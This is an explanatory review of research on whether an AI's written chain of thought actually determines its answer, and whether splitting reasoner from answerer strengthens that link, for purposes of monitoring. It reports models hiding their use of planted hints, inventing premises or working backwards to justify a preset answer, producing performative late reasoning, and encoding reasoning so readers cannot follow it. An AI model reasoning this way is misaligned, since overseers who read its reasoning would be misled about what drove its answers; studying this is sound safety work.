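# Whether separating reasoning from answer generation makes AI answers depend on the reasoning

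## What would it mean for reasoning to constrain an answer?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. It can answer a question straight away, or it can first write out sums, intermediate results and remarks. Researchers call that intermediate text a chain of thought, or written reasoning. Models solve many hard problems better when they write reasoning first. A person or a monitoring program can also read the reasoning to see how the model is arriving at its answer.

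The second use assumes that the reasoning affects the answer. A model may instead write several sensible steps and then give an answer that it reached in another way. One remedy is to divide the system into a reasoner, which produces the reasoning, and an answerer, which produces the answer, and to restrict what the answerer receives. Whether this works depends on what "constrain" means, since the word covers several properties and a system can have some of them without the others.

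### How a transformer writes text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats this with the longer text. It produces both its reasoning and its answer in this same way, as parts of one sequence that starts with the question and ends with the answer.

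Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Real Python's *key-value cache (KV cache)* explains that each attention layer turns a token into three vectors (lists of numbers), called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens to score how much each one matters, then blends their values according to those scores. Keys and values never change once the model has computed them, so it stores them in the key-value cache. Raschka's *KV cache* uses the prompt "Time flies" as an example. The model processes both words and stores their keys and values at every layer. After it chooses "fast" as the next word, it processes only that word, comparing its query with the keys already in the cache.

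When the model reaches the first token of its answer, the cache still holds the keys and values for every word of the question, along with those for the reasoning, and the answer can draw on either. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) say that this access to the whole context allows a model to ignore its reasoning or rely on it only in part.

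Information about the question can also leak less obviously, through the vectors stored at each reasoning token. These vectors come from layers that have already mixed in information from the question, so they can hold more than the visible word does. A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found a harmless example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. As the model wrote a rhyming couplet, its internal state at the line break already represented "rabbit" and "habit", candidate rhymes for the end of a line it had not begun. According to *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026), training shapes each step of computation to help with later tokens as well as the next one, which rewards a model for using easy tokens to work ahead. "The reasoning" can therefore mean either the text or the cached states behind it, and hiding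 the question from the answerer does not by itself remove information about the question from those states.

But a model can do only a limited number of dependent steps without writing anything down. While a transformer computes a single token, information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers, and the model can send a result from the top back to the bottom only by writing a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written reasoning at some point. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. The written reasoning can be decorative when a problem fits within that limit,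 but a problem that exceeds it forces the model to use the text as working memory. Even then, as Korbak and colleagues point out, people may not be able to understand the text, and it may not contain everything relevant.

### The chain and the bypass

Suppose a customer buys three tickets at 14 each and pays with 50. How much change is due? The model writes, "Three tickets cost 42. The customer paid 50, so subtract 42 from 50," and answers 8. Call the question Q, the reasoning R and the answer A. An ordinary model produces the last two with probability

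p(R, A | Q) = p(R | Q) p(A | Q, R)

where p(R | Q) is the probability of writing that reasoning given the question, and the second factor is the probability of the answer given question and reasoning together. A separated system obeys a stricter formula:

p(R, A | Q) = p(R | Q) p(A | R)

The only change is that Q has gone from the last factor. Drawn as arrows of influence, the two systems look like this:

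- Without a bypass: Q → R → A
- With a bypass: Q → R → A, and also Q → A

The question still influences the answer in the separated system, but all of its influence has to travel through the reasoning.

An ordinary model can use both arrows into A but doesn't have to. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish four structures that a model might follow on a given task. They determine which one it follows by intervention, which means changing one part and observing what changes downstream. In the ticket problem, the natural intervention is to change 42 to 40 throughout the reasoning, leave the question unchanged, and have the model produce only the answer.

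| Structure | What influences A | Answer after 42 becomes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | R only | 10 |
| Common cause | Q only | 8 |
| Full connection | Q and R | 8, 10 or something else |
| Isolation | neither | no systematic change |

The shift from 8 to 10 is an indirect effect, the change in the answer when someone alters the reasoning but not the question. The opposite experiment keeps the original reasoning and changes the question so that the customer pays with 60. A constrained answerer still gives 8, because its reasoning still contains 50. An answerer that takes the payment from the question gives 18. The change from 8 to 18 is a direct effect, which indicates that the answerer bypassed the reasoning.

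An answerer constrained by its reasoning inherits every mistake in it, which is why the constrained answerer gives 10 when the right change is 8. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a thought experiment to object to preferring such an answerer. An experimenter hijacks a person's voice and makes it say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The person regains control just in time to name the main language of Paris. Someone honest would say "French" and so fail the test of consistency with the preceding words. The objection is sound as far as accuracy goes, but the constraint has the benefit that anyone who inspects the reasoning is also inspecting what the answer is based on.

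### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split the idea of a chain without a bypass into three properties.

Reasoning is sufficient when the conditional entropy H(A | R) is low. This is the average uncertainty about the answer A that remains after reading the reasoning R. It is zero if the reasoning always determines the answer.

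Completeness requires the conditional mutual information I(Q; A | R) to be near zero, meaning that once the reasoning is known, the question barely helps to predict the answer. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines faithful reasoning by the exact version, p(A | Q, R) = p(A | R). This definition is demanding, because reasoning can be incomplete and still accurate in what it reports. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to treating every omission as unfaithfulness, because any short narrative of a computation spread across a large network must leave things out.

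The remaining property, necessity, is causal. It means that changing the reasoning (R) changes the answer (A). Jia and colleagues stress that nobody can establish this by reading transcripts, however many there are. Researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

They describe the properties as logically independent, and variations on the ticket problem show how they separate:

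- The reasoning is correct and leads to 8 every time, but the answerer works out 8 from the question and never uses the reasoning. A reader could predict the answer perfectly from R, so the reasoning is sufficient. It is not necessary, because the edit to 40 changes nothing.
- The reasoning consists of "work out the change", and an answerer that cannot see the question guesses at random. Knowing the question would not help anyone predict the guess, so completeness holds in a useless way. Sufficiency and necessity both fail.
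- The reasoning gives only the cost, 42, and the answerer fetches the 50 from the question. Editing 42 changes the answer, so the reasoning is necessary, yet it neither fixes the answer nor absorbs everything relevant in the question.

The first two definitions are linked. I(Q; A | R) equals H(A | R) minus H(A | Q, R), so it can never exceed H(A | R), and reasoning that leaves no uncertainty about the answer is automatically complete in this statistical sense. In practice the two scores can still diverge, because Jia and colleagues compute the entropy with an outside reference model. That model may be able to determine the answer from the reasoning, while the model that wrote the reasoning still takes its answer from the question. The link also makes the first case above more troubling, since an answerer that doesn't use its reasoning at all can score perfectly on both statistical measures.

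### Three strengths of constraint

The weakest useful constraint is dependence, which means that changing the reasoning changes the answer when the question stays the same. This is necessity again, and a system can meet it in ways that don't help a reader. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained models to reason in such ways. For one group, they used a fixed codebook to replace numerals and key words in the training examples, which kept the reasoning steps but made them unrecognisable to a reader. Another group learned from examples whose reasoning came from an unrelated task, with date calculations attached to puzzles about binary strings. The content of this unrelated reasoning is irrelevant, but the text can still help because each extra token gives the network another round of internal computation.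 Deleting either kind of reasoning may therefore make the answer worse.

Legible dependence is stronger. Here the influence has to run through what the text means to a reader. Rewording the reasoning should leave the answer alone ("the price for all three comes to 42" should still lead to 8), while a change of meaning should move it. Liu and colleagues use tests of both kinds. They paraphrase the reasoning to expose codes that live in the wording, and they swap in irrelevant reasoning of equal length to expose text that serves only as padding. For the swap, they compare the probability p of the original answer with its probability p′ afterwards:

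score = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 gives about 0.91, a sign that the content matters, and no fall gives zero. A paraphrase test would miss a code that lay in the choice of which facts to mention instead of the choice of words, because that code would survive rewording.

Entailment, the strongest of the three, means that the answer follows from the reasoning by a fixed rule that anyone can check, as 8 follows from "50 − 42" by subtraction. A single transcript that passes this check is little evidence that the answer depended on the reasoning, since a model that bypassed its reasoning would also have written 8. Entailment becomes a constraint when the system can output only what the rule gives. A calculator that receives "50 − 42" returns 8, and one that receives "50 − 40" returns 10, whatever the question was. A model trained to produce the answer from the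 reasoning may follow the rule on every test and still break it on the next input.

The rule applies only to the last step of the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) classify reasoning separately by whether its premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. When they pushed a model's internal activations towards a wrong answer on a sports question, the model supported that answer with the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The answer followed from this invented premise. In other cases, the premises were true but the model's answer did not follow from them. A test of entailment would catch only this second kind of failure.

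### Why the reasoning may still be post hoc

Dependence, legible dependence and entailment all describe the link from R to A, not how the reasoner got from Q to R. Cox and colleagues call reasoning post hoc when the model's answer was determined before the reasoning began. They treat whether contrary reasoning can later override that answer as a separate question. For example, a model might settle on 8 in advance, write its steps to match, and still switch to 10 when someone edits the steps.

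A reasoner given a misleading hint that the change is 12 could write, "Three tickets cost 38. The customer paid 50, so subtract 38 from 50." A fully separated answerer would then give 12. The answer depends on the reasoning, the dependence is legible, and 12 follows by subtraction, but the reasoner wrote 38 only because it leads to 12. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when given a hint about the answer to a hard calculation, sometimes worked backwards to intermediate steps that would lead there. The reasoner could also write only "the answer is 8". Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a reasoner could in principle compute the answer and store it in the text, and Wang and colleagues warn that training the text alone to determine the answer from the outset may produce such traces.

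Faithful reasoning, which accurately reflects how the system reached its answer, is thus different from reasoning that constrains the answer. The LessWrong essay also describes the reverse case. On an easy question, the reasoning and the answer may both reflect the same earlier internal computation, so the reasoning is accurate even though the answer didn't depend on it. Constraint has a more modest value, as the hinted ticket problem shows. Anyone who multiplies 3 by 14 can see that 38 is wrong, and in a separated system that error leaves the answer of 12 with no support. If the system can bypass its reasoning, finding the same error doesn't show what the answer was based on.

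### Where designers place the separation

Designers have tried to cut or narrow the bypass at different points in a system:

- Two-stage text systems pass the written reasoning to a second model, or to a second run of the same model, which produces the answer.
- Attention masks keep everything inside one model and block the answer tokens from reading the question tokens.
- Latent-state designs replace written steps with vectors, for instance by feeding the network's final internal state straight back into its first layer, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes.
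- Looping networks run the same layers repeatedly and refine an internal state or a draft answer on each pass.
- Search systems explore many candidate moves or lines of reasoning and choose an answer from what the search finds.
- Program interpreters and proof checkers take reasoning in a formal language and apply fixed rules to it.
- Learned verifiers are trained models that score reasoning or answers, and a system can use the scores to decide which answer to release.
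- Separately trained reasoners learn from the success of an answerer whose own parameters may stay frozen.

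## When do ordinary language models depend on the reasoning they write?

An ordinary language model can base its answer on the question, its reasoning or both. A design that separates the reasoner from the answerer has to make the answer depend on the reasoning more than it already does in an ordinary model. Researchers estimate this dependence by interfering with the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Their results range from almost no dependence to almost complete dependence, sometimes for the same model on different tasks. They vary because the models, tasks and tests differ.

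### The tests and what each can miss

All of the tests are less reliable when information is redundant. In the ticket problem, a model might work out 8 from the question while also reading "subtract 42 from 50" in its reasoning. It can then still reach 8 if a researcher removes either the reasoning or the question, so each looks unused when it alone is missing, even if the model normally combines them. Reasoning can also repeat itself, so deleting one of three sentences that mention the 42 removes little information.

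The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model write a full chain, kept only its opening sentences (none, then one, then two and so on) and asked for an answer at each cut. If the model gives the same answer at every cut, it could have reached that answer without the chain, but it may still have used the chain when it was there. If adding the fifth sentence doesn't change the answer, the test also can't show whether the model ignored that sentence or had already read enough in the first four. Matching answers are also a poor measure of unfaithfulness. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly on questions where they already leaned strongly towards one answer, whereas unfaithful reasoning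 was more common where they leaned weakly.

Another test replaces the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots, to find out whether the model needs the content or only the extra computation that more tokens allow. A drop in accuracy is ambiguous, because a model trained on few rows of dots may handle them badly. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) shows that transformers can learn to solve certain problems perfectly with filler tokens while failing on the same problems without them, so a model that gains nothing from dots may not have learned to use them.

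Researchers can also insert an error into the reasoning, such as by changing 42 to 40, and then either require an immediate answer or let the model continue writing. If the model continues, it may correct the error. A correct answer could then mean either that the model didn't use its written reasoning or that it used the reasoning closely enough to detect the mistake. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because a model that has to finish a hard problem again may fail for reasons unrelated to the inserted error.

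The reverse experiment measures the direct effect by changing the question and leaving the reasoning fixed. This creates a contradiction that rarely arises in normal use, so a model may recompute the answer only because the question and the reasoning conflict. The test can also overstate how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues note that a chain of reasoning almost always states its answer in the final steps. A model that copies "the answer is 8" from the last line will look fully constrained by its reasoning, even if none of the earlier steps affected the answer.

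Patching works on the model's internal states instead of the text. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) run a model once with reasoning in the prompt and once without. They copy states from the second run into the positions of the reasoning tokens in the first, one layer at a time, and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Call that fall D. They then patch an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning, which gives a control fall C. Apart from small thresholds that suppress noise, their mediation index is

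index = max(0, D − C) / (D + C)

An index of 1 means that only the reasoning positions mattered, and 0 means that they mattered no more than random ones. A low index at a late layer can understate how much the reasoning mattered, because attention may already have carried its content to other positions. Patching can also put the network into states it would never reach by itself, and the control removes only part of that disturbance.

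A planted-hint test instead checks whether the written reasoning mentions an influence on the answer. A researcher adds a cue towards one option to the prompt, checks that the answer moves towards that option and looks for any mention of the cue in the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues describe an early version by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased the worked examples in the prompt. The models gave the answers that the bias favoured and gave other reasons for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite a later finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, acknowledged their use of hints less than 20% of the time. But an answer can still depend on reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. In the ticket problem, a hint of 12 led the reasoner to write 38 for the cost. The answer came from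 that false 38, so an error-insertion test would have found strong dependence.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time and raised its score from 28% to 43%. On three sets of science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model already scored 96% on the easiest science set without reasoning, so there was little for the reasoning to change.

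In one algebra question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It used the altered figure from its reasoning even though the question still contained the correct one.

The model's answers sometimes depended strongly on reasoning that did little to improve accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet this set showed the second-strongest dependence of the eight. Replacing the reasoning with filler dots produced no gain on any set, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. For that model, the benefit seemed to come from the content of the reasoning rather than its length or information hidden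 in its exact wording. The filler result has not held for newer models.

### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

Asking a model a question and its reverse can show that its answer was partly settled before it reasoned, without planting a hint or editing the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) built 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" and collected ten reasoned responses to each question from 15 leading models of the time. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" across similar questions, and the less accurate version was the one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

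Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, almost always answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and correctly cited the hemispheres. It also answered "no" to the reversed question in 63% of responses. In the published example, its written reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

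Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording may affect which facts a model recalls, and that those facts may then determine the answer. But they could also partly detect the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began, which counts against that explanation. Either way, the result is mostly about how the question affects the reasoning. One of the most common patterns was for a model to change facts, such as a film's release date, so that they supported the same answer both times, and such an answer can still follow from the written reasoning.

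Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for when a model's answer becomes fixed. They used the logit lens, which predicts the next word from a network's intermediate state as if the remaining layers were absent. At each step of the reasoning, they checked whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether the text had stated the answer yet. Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, the two checks agreed on only 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 91.6% for one model on a set of knowledge-heavy questions to 4.4% for another on a planning set.

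In 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues' detectors flagged, the readout had stopped changing while the text still read as deliberation. Replacing the text of those steps changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference within chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps also left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. These results are good evidence that much late reasoning has no effect on the answer, but the opening steps may still have determined it. The readout can also miss answers that the network represents across several tokens.

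Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured how much each position in a chain matters. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and asked for the answer. Their score compares M, the margin by which the correct answer's raw score leads the best alternative, before and after the corruption:

score = 100 × (M before − M after) / |M before|

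On grade-school arithmetic, two of the three models lost about 96% of the margin on average, and Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, lost 61.5%. On a logic set built from invented categories ("every wumpus is a zumpus"), the average loss was 84.3% for a DeepSeek model, 20.6% for a Llama model and −52.5% for Gemma. The negative loss means Gemma grew more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning contained an error. It answered 99% of those questions correctly, evidently without relying on the corrupted steps.

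Ye and colleagues conclude that steps stop mattering after a point 70–85% of the way through a chain. In their results table, however, that point ranges from about 63% to 100%, and two models reach it only at the last step of the logic problems. They also concede that a low score after deleting the later steps may mean either that the model ignores a step or that the earlier steps were already enough. Jia and Mu found the opposite trend when they let the model go on writing after an error. Early errors led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, against 22.5% for late ones. An early error has more remaining steps through which to spread, whereas in the truncated design a late error is the last thing the model reads before it answers. Where reasoning matters most therefore depends partly on what the researcher does with the rest of the chain.

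### Steps that matter only together

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 recent models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. They also tested whether each sentence alone was enough to recover the answer. When GPT-5.4 judged the tone of film reviews, its answer changed after only 0.1% of deletions, and a single sentence was enough 98.2% of the time. One word often reveals the tone of a short review, so a capable model has little need for the reasoning.

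Basu and Chakraborty's arithmetic results show why deleting single sentences is not enough to test whether a model depends on its reasoning. Written reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 percentage points, yet deleting any one sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. They call this pattern scaffolding and infer that the reasoning's structure helps but its content doesn't. Redundancy explains the results at least as well, because a model can often reconstruct a missing sentence in an arithmetic solution from those around it.

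Some of the study's results are doubtful. OpenAI's o4-mini, which the study presents as the model that reasons most genuinely, recovered its answer from a single sentence only 1.6% of the time on the film reviews. That task has two possible answers, so guessing would succeed about half the time. A rate that low suggests that many replies could not be scored as either answer. The study also attributes strong dependence on written reasoning to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This comparison is partly circular, because the study classifies Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training based on how it behaved in the tests.

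The patching results are weaker still. For ten questions about common misconceptions, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used a prompt that puts the answer directly after "Let's think step by step", with no reasoning in between, so the answer had little to depend on. They report an index near zero on almost all of these questions and take this as a sign that models bypass their reasoning there. Their arithmetic prompts contain worked solutions, though these came from the dataset, not the model. On 20 such problems, an older chat model called DialoGPT-large had index values from 0 to 0.868, with five at exactly zero. This is some evidence that one model can rely heavily on the text for one problem and hardly at all for another of the same kind.

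### Task difficulty as an explanation

Models often seem to use reasoning when they need it. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. They then varied difficulty with addition problems of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models depended less on their reasoning, and models of every size depended on it less for easier sums.

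Jia and Mu tested the idea on a larger scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted the rest and made the model continue from the altered text. The model could return to the original correct reasoning without mentioning the error, point out the error and fix it, or follow the error to a wrong answer. The table gives each model's ordinary accuracy, followed by the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

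| Model | Grade-school maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5%, then 3.9% | 74.8%, then 22.3% | 57.9%, then 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3%, then 12.4% | 40.8%, then 62.8% | 40.1%, then 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 38.5%, then 5.1% | 52.4%, then 2.7% | 20.2%, then 16.8% |

Within every model, inserted errors caused more wrong answers on the task sets where accuracy was lower. Accuracy can't fully explain this pattern, because the DeepSeek model, which learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, was the least accurate on the hard tasks but followed far fewer errors there than the other two. Jia and Mu attribute this to its tendency to check its own work. By contrast, Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting a sentence changed the answers of two larger DeepSeek-R1 models on grade-school maths more than 90% of the time. The models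 differ in size, but the tests also differ, and a model that relies heavily on its reasoning may do badly when a step is missing yet still correct a false one.

Jia and Mu at first altered numbers only in the maths problems, so the type of error also differed between task sets. They therefore tried other combinations on Gemma. In grade-school maths, false statements in words led to wrong answers in 6.5% of continuations, close to the 3.9% for altered numbers. In a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems, altered numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time. In a statistical model of 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%.

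That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the percentages divide up only the explained variation and the model's difficulty scale puts the multi-step arithmetic set alone at the top level. On two other computational sets from the same collection, altered numbers caused wrong answers less than 20% of the time. The most convincing comparison is among 29 exam subjects that shared one format and one set of error types. The share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

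The labels are also not fully reliable. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the continuations, and the split between ignored and repaired errors changed enormously when they reworded its instructions. The count of wrong answers was much more stable, but two human readers still disagreed with some of those labels. In a random sample of the hard reasoning tasks, the readers judged that the tested model had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. Their figures were 15% for exam questions and 0% for grade-school maths, so the order of the three task types is the same but the gap is smaller.

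### Why some problems need intermediate tokens

A low score is only a rough sign of what makes a problem hard to solve without writing. One cause that theorists can define exactly is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

Suppose five people stand in a row and a list gives a thousand instructions to swap two of them. To find out who ends up in the middle, we can merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, instead of applying the swaps one at a time. This takes about 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and about 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so some lists will be too long for a model that has to answer immediately.

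Complexity theory describes such computation as circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length and some gates can take a majority vote of their inputs. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) cites earlier work showing that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can't solve problems outside TC⁰ without intermediate steps. The paper proves that, without these steps, transformers that store each number in a constant number of bits can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack majority gates.

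Written steps lift this limit. The same paper proves that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, each token can record the output of one gate, and later tokens can look it up through attention. In the paper's experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for shallow models, at combining permutations (the swap problem), repeated squaring and computing a circuit's output.

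The chain of reasoning also has to be long enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds a good deal for serial problems. Filler tokens such as dots can't replace these steps, because they allow more calculations in parallel but don't record the result of one calculation for the next to use. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* points out that a transformer with filler tokens stays within TC⁰ as long as their number grows no faster than a power of the input's length.

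These theorems explain why dependence is sometimes unavoidable, and they give designers a reason to prefer long serial problems when testing for it. They don't show which problems a particular model needs written reasoning to solve. The proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, and the claim that specific problems lie outside TC⁰ often rests on standard assumptions in complexity theory. A large model may have enough layers for every instance that people actually give it. Opaque serial depth, defined by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is an attempt to quantify the limit on hidden serial reasoning for individual designs. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns it into a specific measure, as part of a proposal that AI companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs may allow.

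### How far frontier models get without writing

Language models need written reasoning for far fewer problems than they did a few years ago. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K set, but 5.2% when trained to answer without intermediate steps. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of a comparable set, GSM1k, with no written reasoning.

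That figure comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an evaluation on 37 sets of tasks. The evaluators told the model to give its final answer as the first token, and they confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. They then estimated its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. They think it is probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. They note that the UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

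The estimate depends heavily on one assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few difficult tasks to show where it starts to fail. The evaluators therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. For tasks with short answers, this lowered the central estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes. The scores on individual sets are firmer evidence, and they vary widely. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra followed chains of up to ten linked look-ups perfectly and solved 77% of a set of competition maths problems, but only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen arithmetic puzzles.

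Astra's design may be part of the reason. The news outlet Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, so it can pass its internal state through layers more than once before it writes a token. The theorems about fixed-depth transformers assume that a token passes through each layer once, so the same limit doesn't apply to such a model.

Astra also did better with filler, unlike the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. When the evaluators added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, its accuracy on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points. The effect was much smaller on most other test sets, and a short string of filler made the model worse on one test of strategic scheming. If a model like this becomes more accurate when it writes reasoning, that is not good evidence that the content of the reasoning caused the improvement.

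## Does it help to let a second stage answer from the written reasoning?

Ordinary models tend to use their reasoning on problems they can't answer directly, but often don't use it on easier ones. Having a separate stage write the answer from the reasoning is meant to make the answer depend on the reasoning in both cases. How well this works depends mainly on how much of the question the second stage still receives.

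### Two models that both see the question

Paul, West and colleagues (*Making Reasoning Matter*, 2024) found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it counterfactual reasoning (reasoning that supports a different answer). To address this, they built FRODO, a system of two small language models. The reasoner learns to prefer correct reasoning by training on pairs of correct and counterfactual reasoning. The answerer then receives the question and the reasoning.

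The answerer also trains on both versions. Let R be the correct reasoning for question Q, and A the correct answer. Let R′ be counterfactual reasoning, and A′ the answer it supports. Two of the answerer's three training losses are

−log p(A | Q, R)

−log p(A′ | Q, R′)

Both losses are small when the answerer matches each piece of reasoning with its own answer. In the ticket problem, the answerer would see the same question twice, once with a cost of 42 and the answer 8, and once with a cost of 40 and the answer 10, so it could only tell which answer to give from the reasoning. The remaining loss is lower when the correct answer scores clearly higher after the answerer reads R than after it reads R′.

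Q still appears in both formulas, so the model can still bypass the reasoning, and the training only makes doing so less useful. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, counterfactual reasoning lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter FRODO system by 39.9 percentage points. The drop was 32.2 points for a comparison system that also had a separately trained reasoner and answerer but learned only from correct reasoning. Because both systems had two modules, the extra 7.7 points came from the training method. When FRODO was trained without the counterfactual loss, its drop was 34.6 points. On another dataset, QuaRel, FRODO's drop was only two points larger than the comparison system's.

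FRODO was also more accurate than the comparison system on StrategyQA, at 82.1% against 65.1%, so its stronger dependence on the reasoning didn't make it less accurate. But the dependence figures measure only the indirect effect, so they don't show how much the question still influenced FRODO's answers directly. Paul and colleagues also noticed that the reference reasoning for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, which the comparison system learned to copy. A system that copies the answer from the reasoning can depend heavily on that reasoning without using any of its steps.

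### Subquestions in isolated contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, restricted what the model receives while it reasons. Their method, factored decomposition, has three stages. To answer whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two subquestions about when each band formed. A separate run of the model then answers each one and is given only that subquestion. The answers are 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. If a later subquestion refers to an earlier answer, the model inserts that answer and starts another round. In the last stage, recomposition, the model receives the original question with the list of subquestions and answers, and answers "yes".

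The researchers compared this method with ordinary written reasoning and with an intermediate version in which the model writes the subquestions and their answers in a single context. They tested a model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, isolated contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
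| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no reasoning. Isolation therefore lost about two-thirds of the accuracy that ordinary reasoning had added. This happened partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

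The question-and-answer format accounts for about four-fifths of the rise from 9.6% to 33.6%, since the single-context version, which uses that format without isolation, reached 28.7%. Later subquestions in this format often copy earlier answers, so an error can carry through to the final answer. Isolation made more difference when the user suggested a wrong answer. A run that sees only "When was the band The Shins formed?" doesn't see the suggestion, so it can't change the date to match.

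The suggestion can still affect the subquestions or the recomposed answer, because the model sees the original question at both stages. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the recomposing model could ignore subanswers that don't fit its bias. They also saw cases in which the subanswers supported several options and the model still chose the correct one, so something other than the written reasoning, possibly chance, must have decided between those options.

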